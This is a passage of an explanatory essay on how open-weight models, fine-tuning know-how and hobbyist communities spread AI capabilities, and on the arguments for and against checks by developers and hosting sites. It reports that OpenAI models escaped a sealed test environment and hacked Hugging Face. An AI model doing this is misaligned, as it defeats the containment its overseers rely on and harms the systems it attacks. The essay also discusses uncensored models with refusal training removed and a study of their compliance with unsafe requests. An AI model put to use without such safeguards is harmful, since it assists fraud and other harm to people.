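# How AI capabilities spread through open-source code and informal learning communities, and who could check them

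## How AI code, models and know-how reach people without training

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, copy, change and pass on. Programmers have shared operating systems and web servers this way for decades. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same idea to "open models", whose parameters are public under licences that let people use, study, modify and redistribute them. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Google let anyone download some of their models. Volunteers and small firms publish programs for running and altering those models, and many people publish the versions they have altered.

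Much of the teaching also happens outside universities and workplaces, in *informal learning communities* such as video channels, free courses, forums, chat servers and clubs. A *self-taught developer* is someone who builds with AI without professional training or an employer's review. Such a person can start out knowing nothing and go on to publish a model that no teacher, manager or regulator has looked at.

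People disagree about whether anyone should check what is shared. Some would leave sharing unrestricted, because it lets people learn and build cheaply and because copies are hard to control anyway. Others want the companies that release models, and the sites that host them, to run checks first. Another proposal is to teach the developers themselves. Much depends on how the material spreads and on the *marginal risk* of an open release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

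### One student and a recipe model

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a sixteen-year-old with an old laptop who has never taken a programming course wants a model that turns a list of leftovers into a recipe written the way his grandmother would have written it. He finds a forty-minute video tutorial.

A link under the video leads to a *code repository*, a folder of program files on a site such as GitHub. The site stores every past version of the files and lets anyone copy them all. The folder holds *open-source AI code*, programs that train, change or run AI models and that anyone may read, copy and reuse. He does not read the code. Few beginners would, and the presenter does not ask him to.

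One of the files opens as a *free cloud notebook*, a web page that combines explanation with code and runs the code on a computer in somebody else's data centre. He needs that computer because training takes a graphics processor, a chip that does very many multiplications at once, and his laptop doesn't have a suitable one. Google and other companies lend one for a few hours at a time, typically with about 16 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth, a company that makes training software, lists free notebooks for models of between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and advertises memory savings of 40 to 80 per cent.

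The first block he runs downloads a model as a file of *weights*, the numbers that training has set. The small model he has picked has about three billion of them, and he would learn nothing from reading them. Large companies train such models on thousands of graphics processors over weeks or months, but he has the result in a few minutes. A model whose weights anyone can download and run privately is called an *open-weight model*. The term is narrower than "open source" because the company often keeps back the training data and the code that produced the weights. In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write that open source once meant handing over the blueprint, while open weights hand over only the finished object.

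Some models are *gated*, which means that users must accept terms, identify themselves or win approval before they can download them. Meta asks Llama 3 users to agree to several documents and give personal details. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, read the discussion threads under that model and found users whom Meta had turned down, and other users directing them to re-uploaded copies. The recipe student picks an ungated model without thinking about gating.

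He then types up 400 family recipes as examples, each paired with a list of the leftovers it uses. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. The program gives the model a list of leftovers and the start of the recipe, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It goes through all 400 recipes this way a few times.

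Training all three billion weights would take more memory than the borrowed chip has. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store two copies of the weight, the correction about to be made, and running averages of past corrections. That comes to 48 gigabytes, three times what he has. So the notebook trains an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes the larger model's behaviour. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay frozen and the program learns a compact correction to the large tables of numbers inside the model. For example, a table *W* with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns holds 9 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 3,000 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 3,000 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a table the same size as *W*, but *B* and *A* together hold only 96,000 numbers, about 1 per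 cent as many as *W*.

Across the whole model, this comes to roughly 30 million numbers to train, which take up about half a gigabyte of memory. The frozen weights, compressed to 4 bits each, take up another 1.5 gigabytes. The rest of the chip's memory is free for intermediate results. The finished adapter is a file of about 60 megabytes.

To use the model at home, he has to shrink it again. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its three billion weights take up 6 gigabytes. A conversion program rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels, which needs only 4 bits. This reduces the file to about 2 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A *repackaged copy* is a model that someone other than its developer has compressed or converted like this so that it runs on ordinary computers. Most people download one ready-made. Unsloth's catalogue of them ranges from under a billion parameters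 to 2.4 trillion, which is far too large for any laptop. He loads his own file into a *program for running models locally*, such as llama.cpp, which is among the best known, and can then use the model offline.

At first it works badly. The model keeps adding steps to each recipe until he closes the window. He asks for help on a *chat server*, a set of live group conversations on one subject. The makers of the notebook run this one on Discord. Someone there tells him which line to change, and the recipes then stop where they should. He does not know who that person is or why the fix works. He has been lucky in his helpers and his downloads, since some of the files shared this way are unsafe to open.

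Last, he opens a free account on a *hosting site*, a website where users publish and download code or models. GitHub is the main one for code, Hugging Face for models of every kind, and Civitai for image models. He uploads the adapter and the repackaged copy to Hugging Face and fills in a *model card*, the page that describes a model's training, intended use and limits, with two lines and a photograph of a pie. Such sparse documentation is common. Choksi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pepe and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of models on the site declared their training data, 18 per cent documented possible biases and 31 per cent specified a licence.

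These are rough estimates for a project of this size:

| Step | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video, first run of the notebook | Any laptop with a browser | An evening | None |
| Typing up 400 recipes | The same laptop | Two or three weekends | None |
| Training the adapter | Borrowed 16-gigabyte graphics processor | Under an hour | None, within the free allowance |
| Repackaging, asking for help, running it at home | The notebook, then a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory | An evening | Electricity |
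| Publishing | A browser | Half an hour | None |

Typing takes nearly all of the time. No second person has to look at the model before the public can get it.

### The same release inside a company

A company has people whose job includes delaying releases when necessary. In August 2025 OpenAI published GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary critical of such caution, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones, while Meta was holding back its largest open model. Either decision may have been wrong, but at both companies someone other than the engineer doing the work could make it. The student has no such person, so the only review is his own opinion of the pie recipe.

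The student also lacks testing. Companies pay people to attack a model and find its faults before customers do (red-teaming), and they train models to decline harmful requests (*refusal training*). Tan and colleagues argue that this work, along with watching for harms that emerge later, takes steady investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide. Their position paper includes no measurements, but the student's case supports their argument, since red-teaming his model would take longer than building it. He does benefit from starting with a model that a company had trained and very likely tested, but nobody has tested it since he changed it.

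Licences also restrict what people may do with a shared model. Meta's licence for Llama 3 excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, forbids using the model's output to train other models, and requires anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version to put "Llama 3" in its name. Other developers attach a *use-restricted licence*, which permits copying but forbids listed harmful uses. Individuals mostly improvise. Choksi and colleagues describe a popular image model that one person made by merging several others. The owner warns on its card that some of these derive from a leak and from sites "that could be interpreted as illegal". Many owners are less open about such problems, but the warning did not settle who held the rights, and users in the discussion threads could not work out whether they were allowed to use the model commercially.

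A company that runs a model on its own servers still handles every request after release, so it can keep records, notice a pattern of abuse, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that a third of the 172 biomedical papers citing that model came out after its retirement. On a larger sample, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 7,067 papers that used at least one closed model its provider had since shut down, or 34.3 per cent of all papers using the major providers' closed models. This is a nuisance for science, because nobody can run the experiments again, but it is also good evidence that a provider can end everyone's access to a model it hosts.

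The student can watch a download counter and delete his page, but he cannot see what anyone does with the recipes, and deleting the page does not remove the copies on other people's machines. A company that publishes open weights has no more control after release. OpenAI cannot recall GPT-OSS, just as the student cannot recall his adapter. The two cases differ in what happened before release.

A model or piece of code is "unvetted" here if nobody except its maker had to review it, test it or clear it legally before the public could download it, and if nobody monitors it or can recall it afterwards. Plenty of unvetted work is still excellent, and vetting by a company has a weakness too, because the company decides what counts as passing. Tan and colleagues cite recent work on auditing advanced AI that found companies "writing their own rules".

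### How large the channels are

Hugging Face, the largest hosting site for models, has grown very fast. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models during 2025, nearly doubling both figures in the year. By September it had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. AI World, which tracks the site's contents, reports that the first million models took over 1,000 days, counting from March 2022, and the second million took 335.

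Many of the three million models on Hugging Face are hardly used. When the company made its spring count, about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular, one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The recipe model will almost certainly be among those with fewer than 200. The upload count alone is a poor reason to worry about amateurs, because hardly anyone opens most of the files.

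Judging by download figures, amateurs, or at least independent developers, play a bigger part than that suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) compiles the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads in all. Drawing on that work, Hugging Face reports that models uploaded by developers with no company or institution behind them rose from 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Most of these developers compressed, adapted and passed on models that large laboratories had trained, and so came to decide much of what an ordinary user can run. A beginner who thinks he is downloading a company's model is often getting a copy uploaded by one of these developers.

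Many derivative models are built on a few base models. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, puts the number of models built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source in that report is Unsloth, whose free notebooks the student might have used.

Model size also determines who can take part. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face from mid-June to mid-July 2026, ranging from 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest takes up about 1 gigabyte and the largest about 1,900. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 0.8 billion parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a typical downloaded model still runs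 easily on a laptop. Some of these downloads come from automated systems that repeatedly fetch small models, and Hugging Face warns that they inflate the counts. Professional researchers also use modest models. Among the papers in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that used open-weight language models of known size, the median was 8 billion parameters, small enough for a compressed copy to run on hobbyist hardware.

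The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford University's AI Index count of over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from 1 million in 2020, and adds that a public project is not necessarily open in any meaningful sense. AI agents also draft a growing share of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that this share rose from 17 per cent in March 2026 to over 40 per cent in September. This makes publishing code even easier for people without training. A student who cannot write the code can ask an agent for it, and may then publish it without being able to check it.

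### What people do on r/LocalLLaMA

Counts of accounts and files don't show how people learn. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at that, through a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. The forum is named after Meta's Llama models, but its members now discuss any model that people can run on their own computers. By April 2025 it ranked in the top 1 per cent of Reddit forums by size.

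The researchers gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into topics, and the team chose 23 topics relevant to its questions. The team then closely read 134 of the most-commented posts in those topics, along with 2,270 comments. One researcher did all the coding and discussed it regularly with the team. The paper describes the sample inconsistently, elsewhere giving it as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. A more important limit on the conclusions is that the method favours busy threads. It shows what members argue about at length, but gives less evidence about quick questions that get quick answers, like those the recipe student asked on his chat server.

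Across the whole period, 61,408 different people commented. In the sample, the median commenter wrote one comment, and a small core wrote far more. Lee and colleagues describe a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and industry workers, and mention members who sell custom models or installations to businesses. They did not survey anyone, so the study can't establish what share of the forum is self-taught. It also leaves out people who only read the forum, probably beginners especially.

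Members gave practical reasons for choosing open models. One complained that a company had changed its hosted model without notice and broken work that depended on it. Another used language models in therapy and could not let patients' words leave the building. Cost was another reason, because further experiments are almost free once someone owns the hardware. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. But another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

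Some members wanted an *uncensored model*, an open-weight model whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed. They used such models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. They found company safety filters paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". The members the study quotes on misuse did not think free fine-tuning added much danger, reasoning that there will always be bad actors whatever models are available.

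The main deterrent was difficulty. Installation instructions were scattered across many repositories, and one member asked why running a language model should be harder than running a web browser. Others found open models weaker in general ability and in languages other than English.

The study describes how forum members build on one another's work without anyone assigning it. Someone posts something useful but unfinished, such as a fine-tuned model in only one size or a compressed copy with no test of how much quality it has lost. Commenters say what is missing, often bluntly, and then some of them supply it. In one case, a member had fine-tuned a model by a new method but could not afford to train bigger versions, so others donated computing time, trained three more sizes and shared compressed copies. In another, several people pooled their measurements of how models behave at 8, 6, 5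 and 4 bits per weight into a table that no single member could have made. When updates to a popular program kept breaking people's set-ups, an experienced member started a separate, steadier version.

Forum members do review one another's work, sometimes sharply. They caught one another picking flattering benchmarks, and reported models that scored well but failed on real tasks. But the examples that Lee and colleagues give concern whether a model is good, compatible or honestly described. None shows a member asking whether a model might hurt someone before passing it on. Such questions may still arise, since the researchers were not looking for them. The peer review they documented therefore differs from the work of a company's red team, which tests whether a model could cause harm.

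### What anyone can take back

People move on quickly from one model to the next release. Choksi and colleagues collected 1,122,334 models that 247,838 authors had on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had drawn any discussion, which lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Larger groups faded faster, whereas in ordinary software projects popularity tends to help a project last. Activity across the site still grew, with 769 per cent more comments in the last three months of the data than in the first three.

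The six weeks measure how long anyone is around to answer a question or hear a warning about a model, not how long the model stays in use. The study counts only discussion, so it misses a person who runs a two-year-old model every day and never comments. The model file can last for years after the discussion stops.

Code is easier to correct than models or know-how. A project's maintainers can publish a correction, and everyone who updates will get it. Users on r/LocalLLaMA have complained about updates that broke older model files, which shows how fast changes reach people, including unwelcome ones. But maintainers cannot delete copies that other people have made, and anyone who never updates keeps the old fault.

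Model weights are harder than code to correct or withdraw after release. Choksi and colleagues found that developers rarely revise a released model. They use their computing power to train a new one instead, and outsiders contribute little beyond corrections to the documentation. If a hosting site deletes a model's page, downloads from that page stop, but copies already on private disks keep working. The study's list of models with the most sustained discussion even includes a leaked model that the French company Mistral never meant to publish and that an individual had uploaded without a licence.

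Know-how cannot be recalled at all, because people who have learned to fine-tune a model still know how after the tutorial is deleted. Their skills and tools also carry over from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues found that members highly valued the file formats and programs that outlast any single release. When a better small model comes out, the student can keep his 400 recipes and his notebook, change the model's name in one line, and have a new version by the evening.

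## The case for sharing without restrictions

Nobody can recall a model or a skill once it has spread, so restrictions have to apply earlier, to the company that releases a model or the site that hosts it. Some people think there should be no such restrictions. The oldest form of their view comes from the free-software movement of the 1980s, which held that people should control the programs they use.

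The newest case for unrestricted sharing comes from industry. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models in July 2026. Microsoft responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, GitHub, Hugging Face and Unsloth, the last three of which provide services that a student like the one with the recipes relies on. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that builds open tools for cyber defence. *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026)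 puts its membership at more than 120 by early August. Washington had imposed no blanket ban by mid-October, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures such as procurement bans.

Most of these people want some rules. The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and the Alliance wants rules against malicious misuse. A full case for unrestricted sharing therefore has to combine arguments from several groups, and some of the people making them would reject the conclusion.

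### Running a program for any purpose

"Free" in *free software* refers to liberty, and a free program may cost money. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the movement's own definition, lists four freedoms: to run a program, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The movement decided that the first, which it calls freedom 0, was more basic than the others. It is the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". Any person or organisation may use the program for any kind of job, without having to tell the developer or anyone else.

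A licence that restricts use does not meet this definition. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman, the movement's founder, argues that such licences would achieve little. A condition against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture fails because courts enforce licences, and a state that tortures will not let its courts stop it. Conditions would also multiply because people disagree about ethics. One author would ban meat processing and another only pork, and anyone who built a system from hundreds of components would have to check the conditions on each one. Stallman also thinks such conditions are wrong in themselves, just as it would be wrong for a pen's maker to control what people write with it, even if they write an order for torture.

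License terms are already piling up as people combine AI models. Users of a popular image model, which its owner had made by merging several others, could not tell whether they were allowed to use it commercially. A student who combines one person's base model with another's adapter and a third person's training examples takes on three sets of terms, and probably won't read any of them.

However, Freedom 0 only limits what a licence may forbid. It does not oblige anyone to release a model or host someone else's, so a hobbyist who accepts it can still decide not to publish a model made for fraud. Under the GNU definition, a program that rejects certain inputs still respects Freedom 0, because users are free to change it. By the same reasoning, a company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests does so too, but a licence that forbade users to undo the training would violate their freedom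 to change the program. Stallman also says that developers choose which functions to build, and need not build ones that suit activities they disapprove of.

### Public scrutiny

The second argument is that shared work is safer because more people can inspect it. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues in its letter *AI security has to be built in the open* that open source earned its place in the economy "not by being free, but by being observable". The letter's signatories expect a broad community to examine open models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

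The most detailed statement of this case comes from the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Columbia University and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, held in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of the meeting, concludes that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, local fixes and oversight from more than one culture. One of its technical examples is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of tools that separate the internal activity of an open model into parts that researchers can begin to interpret. Another is that some standard measures of a model's accuracy require the probability behind each answer, which certain closed services do not provide.

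The Alliance's favourite example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during internal testing and hacked the site. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model they control, but it is not an example of public scrutiny, because nobody found a fault by reading open code.

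Scrutiny works better on code than on models, because a programmer can read the line of code that contains the fault. Tan and colleagues point out that without a model's training data and methods, outside researchers can't verify the company's safety claims or fully explain the model's behaviour, and can only study its outputs. Most models also get no scrutiny. Only 8.5 per cent of those that Choksi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face had drawn any discussion.

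Public files do not reveal harmful uses, which happen on private machines. Freedom 0 protects this privacy, and the GNU definition adds that people may change a program and use their changes privately "without even mentioning that they exist". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the companies behind open-weight models do not know how people are using them. Even if a million people read a recipe model's files, they would not discover that someone had used it to write fraudulent emails.

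Public hosting lets outsiders see what people publish. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) could draw on 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models because their makers had posted them openly. If the same people had traded files privately, researchers would have known much less. Outsiders can therefore find bugs, some bad behaviour and some tools that their makers advertise for harmful purposes, but they rarely find the harmful acts themselves.

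The letter's main critic is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and he opposes banning them. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence would take years even in the best case.

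The signatories reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This argument is persuasive for software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but much less so for disease. Neither side offers a measurement that would settle the matter. Amodei wants to answer the question by testing models before release.

### Keeping power and learning from a few companies

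The letter's signatories also want the gains of AI to be "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Open weights let a small firm or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can keep their data in-house and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure at one company harms everyone at once.

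Events in 2026 made this concern more concrete. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cited the broadcaster CNBC in reporting that a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, after which it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. In July, another CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described the government choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A company or a government can cut off someone who depends on a closed model, but it cannot do this to the recipe student, who has his file on his laptop.

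The long list of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asks in its headline whether such support is genuine. The signatories' commercial interests do not make their argument wrong, but the 235 industry signatures cannot all be treated as independent judgements. Two months later Nvidia, a leading signatory, agreed to buy the hosting site Hugging Face. If the letter is right about single points of failure, that concern applies to hosting sites too.

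Tan and colleagues make the more basic objection that weights are "inert" without the computing power, money and engineering to use them, which they think only a small elite has. Volunteers who write tests and tools for open models may mostly be doing free work for large firms, and companies can stop releasing models at any time. The objection is largely right about the largest models, since a model with 952 billion parameters is too big to run on a laptop, but it is wrong about the small models that most people download, as the student's work on a borrowed chip over spare weekends shows.

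So open weights spread the ability to use and alter models much more widely than the ability to make them. More than 150,000 derivative models depend on Alibaba's willingness to keep releasing Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for shared computing and for institutions to maintain open models. The letter also asks for wider access to computing power. Both proposals rest on the view that openness is necessary but not enough, and neither requires restricting sharing.

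The objection does least to weaken the part of this argument about learning. A student who can take a model apart learns things that using one through a web page doesn't teach, and a three-billion-parameter model is large enough to learn on.

### Neutral tools and punishable acts

Stallman's comparison of software to a pen also implies that the law should punish the person who commits fraud, not the toolmaker, because a general tool can be used for good or bad purposes. Contributors to an open-source deepfake project have defended their work to interviewers in similar terms.

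A blunt recent version of this case comes from the developer of a program that removes refusal training from models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he calls that training "censorship" and says his program "turns a model into an answering machine." On this view, an uncensored model gives people information, and they are responsible for what they do with it.

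This argument has some merit. Members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted uncensored models for horror stories, and the Hugging Face investigators ran into refusals while trying to stop a crime. Models refuse based on the wording of a request, often without any information about who is asking or why.

Critics worry because the description of an answering machine is also literally accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the unsafe requests on average, and modified ones complied substantially more often. Refusal training was stopping most of these requests, so removing it changes what the tool does. But unmodified models already answered about one in five, and the effect of modification has to be measured against that baseline.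 The experiment measured only compliance. It can't establish the marginal risk, because it can't show whether anyone acted on an answer or could have found the same information in a library.

François and colleagues favour openness but accept a limit to the neutrality argument. They compare a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse deliberately or by accident, but call a system designed and tuned for harm "akin to a weapon: regardless of context, it is likely to cause harm". Stallman's remark that developers choose which functions to build supports the same distinction. The recipe model is like the hammer. A model that its maker has trained and advertised for attacking other people's computers is much closer to a weapon, and the maker cannot plausibly blame its purpose entirely on the user. An uncensored general model falls somewhere between, because its maker has removed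 an obstacle to every use without choosing a particular one.

Punishing the act also requires catching someone. This often works for fraud, where a victim notices the loss and the money can be traced. It works badly when the offender is anonymous and abroad, or when one person can harm thousands of people before anyone complains. For a harm as large as an epidemic, punishment comes too late to help much. Most countries already regulate tools with such considerations in mind, letting almost anyone buy kitchen knives but very few people buy explosives. A defender of neutrality can accept that and still argue that AI models should be treated like knives. The disagreement is then about how much damage a model can do, which the pen analogy cannot settle.

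The same defenders can fairly point out that much of the harm from AI is not deliberate. François and colleagues think the debate over openness focuses on malicious users and neglects careless deployment and mistakes by well-meaning developers, which they think cause many of today's most pressing risks. Criminal law can do little about these unintended harms.

### Whether it would spread anyway

The last argument is that restrictions are futile. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted by François and colleagues, says security specialists generally think sharing security tools helps defenders more than it harms them, since adversaries would often get the tools anyway. Nvidia writes that closed weights do not stop determined attackers. The July letter's signatories add that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

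The argument that restricting a tool is futile depends on the claim that someone else would build it anyway, which is usually true. It also depends on the separate claim that the other version would be as good, as easy to get and available as soon.

Michigan Public reports that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but became much more accessible in the months before May 2026. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between this and offering the finished models to everyone. In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their guardrails had been removed, so people without the skill to modify a model could find one by searching.

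Quality also depends on sharing. When a member of r/LocalLLaMA could afford to fine-tune a model in only one size, others donated the computing time for three more sizes, which is help that someone working alone and in secret doesn't get.

Perrigo writes that open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones. That gap can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers get comparable tools. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners first, partly to create such a head start. Advocates of open models reply that this leaves out every defender outside that group, and Hugging Face's trouble with closed tools suggests the complaint is serious.

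People who are each replaceable can still speed up a project together. Suppose a tool takes twenty steps, each of which takes a month and builds on the one before. For every step, one person is ready to do the work, and if that person declines, someone else will finish it a month later than they would have.

| People who decline | Months until the tool is ready |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 30 |
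| 20 | 40 |

Any one of the twenty can truthfully say that the tool would exist without them, and that declining would delay it by only 5 per cent. Yet together they halve the time it takes. The effect is even harder to see if two people would have finished each step on the same day, because either could drop out without causing any delay. All forty could then say that their own contribution made no difference, but if they all dropped out and a third person finished each step a month later, the tool would take 40 months instead of 20.

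The example supports the hobbyist who thinks that stopping alone would achieve little, but not the conclusion that a rule covering all twenty hobbyists would achieve little. It also gives two reasons against restrictions. A rule that covers only two of the twenty delays the tool by only two months, and if the tool is useful, people go without its benefits for that time. Real projects are more complicated, since their steps overlap and a delay in one may not hold up the rest.

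National rules have this same limited reach. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and a US ban on their use by American businesses would not remove copies from criminals' computers. Amodei makes the same point against the ban, and prefers limits on selling advanced chips to China because training depends on those chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The argument that spread is inevitable is strong for weights that are already public, but much weaker for models that nobody has released yet.

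### The cost to students and researchers in poorer countries

Defenders of open sharing also reply that restrictions would burden individuals more than large companies. A large company can hire a lawyer to read the terms and an engineer to run the required tests. A student has neither and may give up. Llama 3 required only a form and an approval, and even that turned some applicants away.

The burden is likely to be heavier in poorer countries. For a researcher who earns $300 a month, a $20 monthly subscription to a closed model takes nearly 7 per cent of income, while a small open model costs only the electricity once it is on a laptop. The open model also works when the connection fails, and the supplier can't switch it off if governments fall into dispute. To keep one country's restrictions from binding people elsewhere, the GNU definition lets a free licence mention export rules but not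 make obeying them a condition of use.

Sharing models also matters for languages other than English. Tan and colleagues note that most successful language models have concentrated on English and a few other well-supplied languages, which led public projects to build open models for languages including Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian. These are the languages of rich countries with access to public supercomputers, but the countries split their resources so finely that no project had enough computing power for a leading model. Researchers working in a poorer country's language have more reason to start from someone else's weights. François and colleagues also found a shortage of multilingual safety tests, which local researchers are well placed to write if they have access to the models. There is little direct evidence on poorer countries, though, so this part of the case rests mainly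 on reasoning about costs.

The strength of this case depends on the restriction. A blanket ban on open weights or identity checks on every download would badly hurt the researcher on $300 a month. The mandatory tests that Amodei supports would apply only to sufficiently capable models, so they would not affect the recipe student. He also welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. European law similarly exempts some open-source AI from certain duties.

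Defenders of open sharing still have reason to distrust such a threshold. Small models keep improving, so a threshold that no laptop model reaches this year may cover some of the models on a student's laptop in a few years unless someone raises it.

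## The case for checks by those who release and host models

Supporters of checks can accept much of this, and few of them want to inspect recipe models. Their case starts with the fact that a company can delay a release but can't take back a model's weights once they are out. It therefore has to find out before release anything it needs to know in time to act on.

The value of delaying a release depends on what the company does in the meantime. Suppose that a month's delay deprives users of 1 unit of benefit, that the model has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that would do 100 units of harm, and that a month of testing would find half of such faults in time to fix them. Waiting then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm on average, which equals the benefit lost. Better tests or a more harmful fault would make waiting worthwhile. If the tests are useless, or the company would release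 the model whatever the results, waiting prevents no harm. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if attackers break into a hospital that could have defended itself with the new model.

No agency could supervise what millions of users do at home, but most of them start from models made by a few companies and download them from a few sites. Checking only the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face would cover about half of all downloads and leave nearly all models alone. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) counts distributors, alongside developers and governments, among those whose mistakes could contribute to such an attack. This argument is weaker for models altered to do harm, which may never become popular enough to be among the 200.

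### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* why the rules websites have used for decades to remove posts and videos fit models badly. They studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and argue that a model is both content and a tool.

A generative model is content because it can reproduce training material it has memorised and approximately reconstruct more. A site that hosts one may in effect be hosting copyrighted pictures or illegal images, even though nobody can open the file and see a picture. This exposes the developer and the site to legal claims, and to pressure from copyright holders and governments.

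A model is also a tool that people can use in ways neither its maker nor its host foresaw. One vile image may distress the people who see it, but someone can connect a model to an automated system that spreads such images across the internet, even if the model's maker intended no harm.

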